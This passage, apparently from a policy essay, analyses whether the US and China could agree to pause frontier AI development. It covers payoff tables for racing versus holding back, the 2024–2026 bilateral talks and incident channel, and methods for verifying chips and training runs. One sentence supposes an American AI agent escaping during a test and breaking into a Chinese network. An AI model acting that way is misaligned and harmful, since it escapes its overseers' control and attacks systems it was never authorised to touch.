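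If racing while the other country holds back is worth 5, the expected value of racing is 2 + 3*p*, where *p* is the chance that the other country holds back. That is more than the 4*p* expected from holding back, whatever the value of *p*. A government with these preferences would therefore race even if it trusted its rival completely.

Much of the argument about China is over which number describes Beijing. People who expect it to exploit a pause assume 5. Chinese officials' constant complaints about foreign "technological monopoly" give this some support, because they show how much Beijing values not depending on a stronger rival. The Party journal's warning that AI could threaten human survival fits 3 better, as does the Party's habit of restricting anything powerful that it can't direct.

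A third possibility, not shown in the table, is that China's leaders see frontier AI as a useful industrial tool that is neither very dangerous nor decisive. They would then have little reason to want mutual restraint, and might prefer a mutual race because better models bring growth. Much of the evidence that Beijing isn't racing to AGI points to this attitude, so it is reassuring about China's ambitions but doesn't suggest that Beijing would join a pause.

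Each government also has to guess the other's payoffs. If Beijing values racing alone at 3 but thinks Washington values it at 5, it will expect Washington to race and will race too. Talk of AI dominance from American leaders, such as Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", makes Beijing more likely to think this.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use similar tables. In one, a country scores 3 if both countries hold back or if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these numbers, racing still does better than holding back if the other country races, and equally well if it doesn't. Their case therefore depends on their other claim, that one country's restraint makes the other's more likely.

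If monitoring let a country detect cheating early and restart its own work, it might lose much less by holding back alone. Suppose racing alone is worth 3. Raising the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 1.5 lowers the chance of the other side's restraint that a country needs before it holds back, from two thirds to one third. If racing alone is worth 5, monitoring isn't enough, and the cheater must also face a penalty worth more than 1 point, such as severe economic sanctions.

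Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a harsher penalty, in which each country threatens to sabotage any project that gets too close to superintelligence. This would not require trust or a treaty. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became well protected against hacking, countries would have to threaten missile strikes instead, and one might hit the wrong data centre.

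### What the two governments have agreed

The official talks began in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Trump returned to office in 2025, the second round of talks never took place, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

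Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (CGTN, *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House had not formally announced it by then (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). Trump said the leaders had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, described a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals.

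That aim is much easier to agree on than a pause, because neither government would have to restrain itself. Bessent said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", while Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). If each side believes the other is negotiating out of weakness, both will be tempted to wait for better terms.

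Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that the two governments were planning the first round of talks for the middle of September. Expectations were low. One person quoted in *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026) thought the negotiators would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

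After Xi visited Washington in late September, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two statements, which are almost identical. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue's name is not evidence that it deals with AI far beyond human abilities. Both statements mention the "next exchange", in November, which suggests that the September meeting took place.

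An incident channel could be useful even if neither country slows down. If an American AI agent escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese network, Washington could use the channel to explain that it had not ordered an attack, though the channel would not make an escape less likely. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the new working groups.

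Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi said that AI should remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how this would work.

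In Shenzhen, the American president opposed regulation more openly than Xi did. Because Washington rejects limits, Beijing has never had to accept or refuse a real American offer, and Xi gives up nothing by calling for human control. His call therefore doesn't show that he wants a slowdown.

Unofficial contacts have examined the dangers in more depth. Scientists and policy experts from both countries have continued to discuss loss of control and AI-enabled cyber and biological threats, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University. These experts can't commit their governments, but they could prepare definitions and inspection methods that officials might use later.

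### What each side would have to check

To verify a pause, each country would need to know roughly how many AI chips the other has, where they are and what they are being used for. The table shows what outsiders could find out with and without help from the country being checked.

| | Without access | With inspectors | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Estimates from factory output, trade and sales | Serial numbers and counts from the factory onwards | Chips that companies bought or smuggled earlier |
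| Data centres | Satellite images of buildings, cooling and power equipment | Visits and electricity records | Small sites and ordinary-looking buildings |
| Training runs | Very little | Computer logs and tests of the work itself | Training that resembles ordinary use |

New chips are much easier to count than existing ones because few factories can make them. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China is more than twenty times the number needed for a 90-day training run of 10^26 operations. An agreement would have to begin with both countries declaring their chips, and an honest Chinese declaration would reveal which companies had evaded American law.

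Inspectors could check a declared training run in four steps:

1. The operator regularly saves a copy of the model and a record of the data it is using.
2. Inspectors pick two consecutive copies at random.
3. They repeat the training between those copies on computers they trust.
4. They compare the results, and check that the declared work accounts for all the computing the chips did.

A pause would be easiest to police for pretraining. Reinforcement learning is harder because it looks much like running models for customers, but a pause that covered only pretraining would still allow a lot of progress.

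China would have less time than the United States to catch a violation, because a training run that would take months at Huawei's Horinger site could take about a week at Colossus 2. American inspectors might manage with monthly checks, but Chinese inspectors would need to monitor the largest American sites almost constantly, which Washington would find hard to accept.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors want the two countries to agree on a "verified slowdown", with companies open about "everything but the model weights" (Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026)). This openness would make cheating harder, but it would also give Chinese laboratories the training methods that now help keep American companies ahead. Beijing therefore has more reason to like the idea than Anthropic or OpenAI has.

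Rendall and colleagues doubt that countries would accept enough monitoring. They also expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. Counting chips could therefore support a pause of some years, but probably not a permanent ban.

### Why an equal freeze would suit China badly

If both countries agreed to add no more AI chips, the United States would keep a computing power advantage of roughly seven to one, according to Epoch AI's figures.

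Beijing might do better by waiting. In Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030, the ratio is worse for China than seven to one only if Washington enforces strict controls and Chinese chip production also grows slowly. These figures don't measure quite the same thing, but they show why a government confident in Huawei would refuse a freeze. A freeze should be more attractive to a government that expected Huawei to fail.

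China has faced a similar choice before. In 1963 it refused to join a treaty banning most nuclear tests, denouncing it as an attempt by the existing nuclear powers to keep their monopoly. It tested its first bomb the next year and signed a complete test ban only in 1996, two months after what it said was its last test. AI differs from nuclear weapons because China would be at risk if an American company lost control of a system. But the history suggests that Beijing is more willing to accept limits on a technology once it has the capabilities those limits would block.

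Other limits would treat China better. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, on the blog Continuations, proposes limiting the gigawatts of new data centres each country can build. If the United States had 14 units of capacity and China 2, and each added 2, the ratio would fall from seven to one to four to one. Huawei's entire 2026 output would need about 2.2 gigawatts, so a limit of 3 gigawatts a year might not restrict China's use of Huawei chips, a problem American negotiators would see immediately.

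A cap on model capability would also favour the country that is behind. If neither country could go beyond the best American models of December 2026, Chinese laboratories could keep improving their models until they reached that level. This is probably the kind of pause that Beijing would accept most readily and that Americans who want to keep their lead would like least.

Beijing might also ask for chips in return for restraint. The Fudan researchers call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in talks on AI. But chips delivered to China would stay there if the agreement collapsed. Washington could instead offer rented chips in other countries, since it could cut off access if China cheated, but Beijing would dislike the offer for the same reason.

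### How much the promising signals count

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the optimistic case. MIRI is an American organisation that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The signals listed in the paper include Xi's July 2026 call to "forestall loss of control", Ding Xuexiang's warning at Davos against "reckless competition", and a 2023 speech in which China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

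Xi's and Ding's statements are highly authoritative and show that China's leaders consider AI a danger that countries should manage together. However, none of the government statements on MIRI's list commits China to a pause. Xi asked for laws, monitoring and emergency systems. Zhang's stop button could mean switching off a dangerous system, which is much less demanding than an agreement not to build one. The explicit support for a pause comes from Zeng Yi, a scientist who signed the 2023 open letter.

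China also signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which says that countries should address many AI risks through cooperation. The United States signed it too, and its companies went on to build far more capable models. Signing such a document is therefore weak evidence that a country will slow down. The nuclear agreement of 2024 is more specific, but it required little change from either country unless one had wanted to let AI launch nuclear weapons.

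In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025), a researcher at Tsinghua, explains such statements more sceptically. Dong argues that governments compete to define AI risk because the definition affects who makes the rules. In Dong's account, American talk of dangerous frontier models makes American companies essential partners in controlling them, while China's description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance. If Dong is right, a Chinese call for global governance may be partly a bid for influence, though the fears behind it can still be real.

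China has also been vague about what it wants from the new dialogue. An article from CISS criticizes China for not publicly setting out a clear agenda or specific objectives, which lets the United States shape much of the discussion. A government eager for a slowdown would probably have proposed one, but China may be waiting to see whether the United States is serious.

MIRI's list is still useful evidence against the claim that China would never consider limits. The statements on it would let Chinese leaders present a slowdown as their own long-standing policy rather than a concession to the United States. A Chinese proposal for a specific limit on training, with foreign inspectors at a site such as Horinger, would be much stronger evidence, because Beijing would have to give up secrecy and computing power to carry it out.
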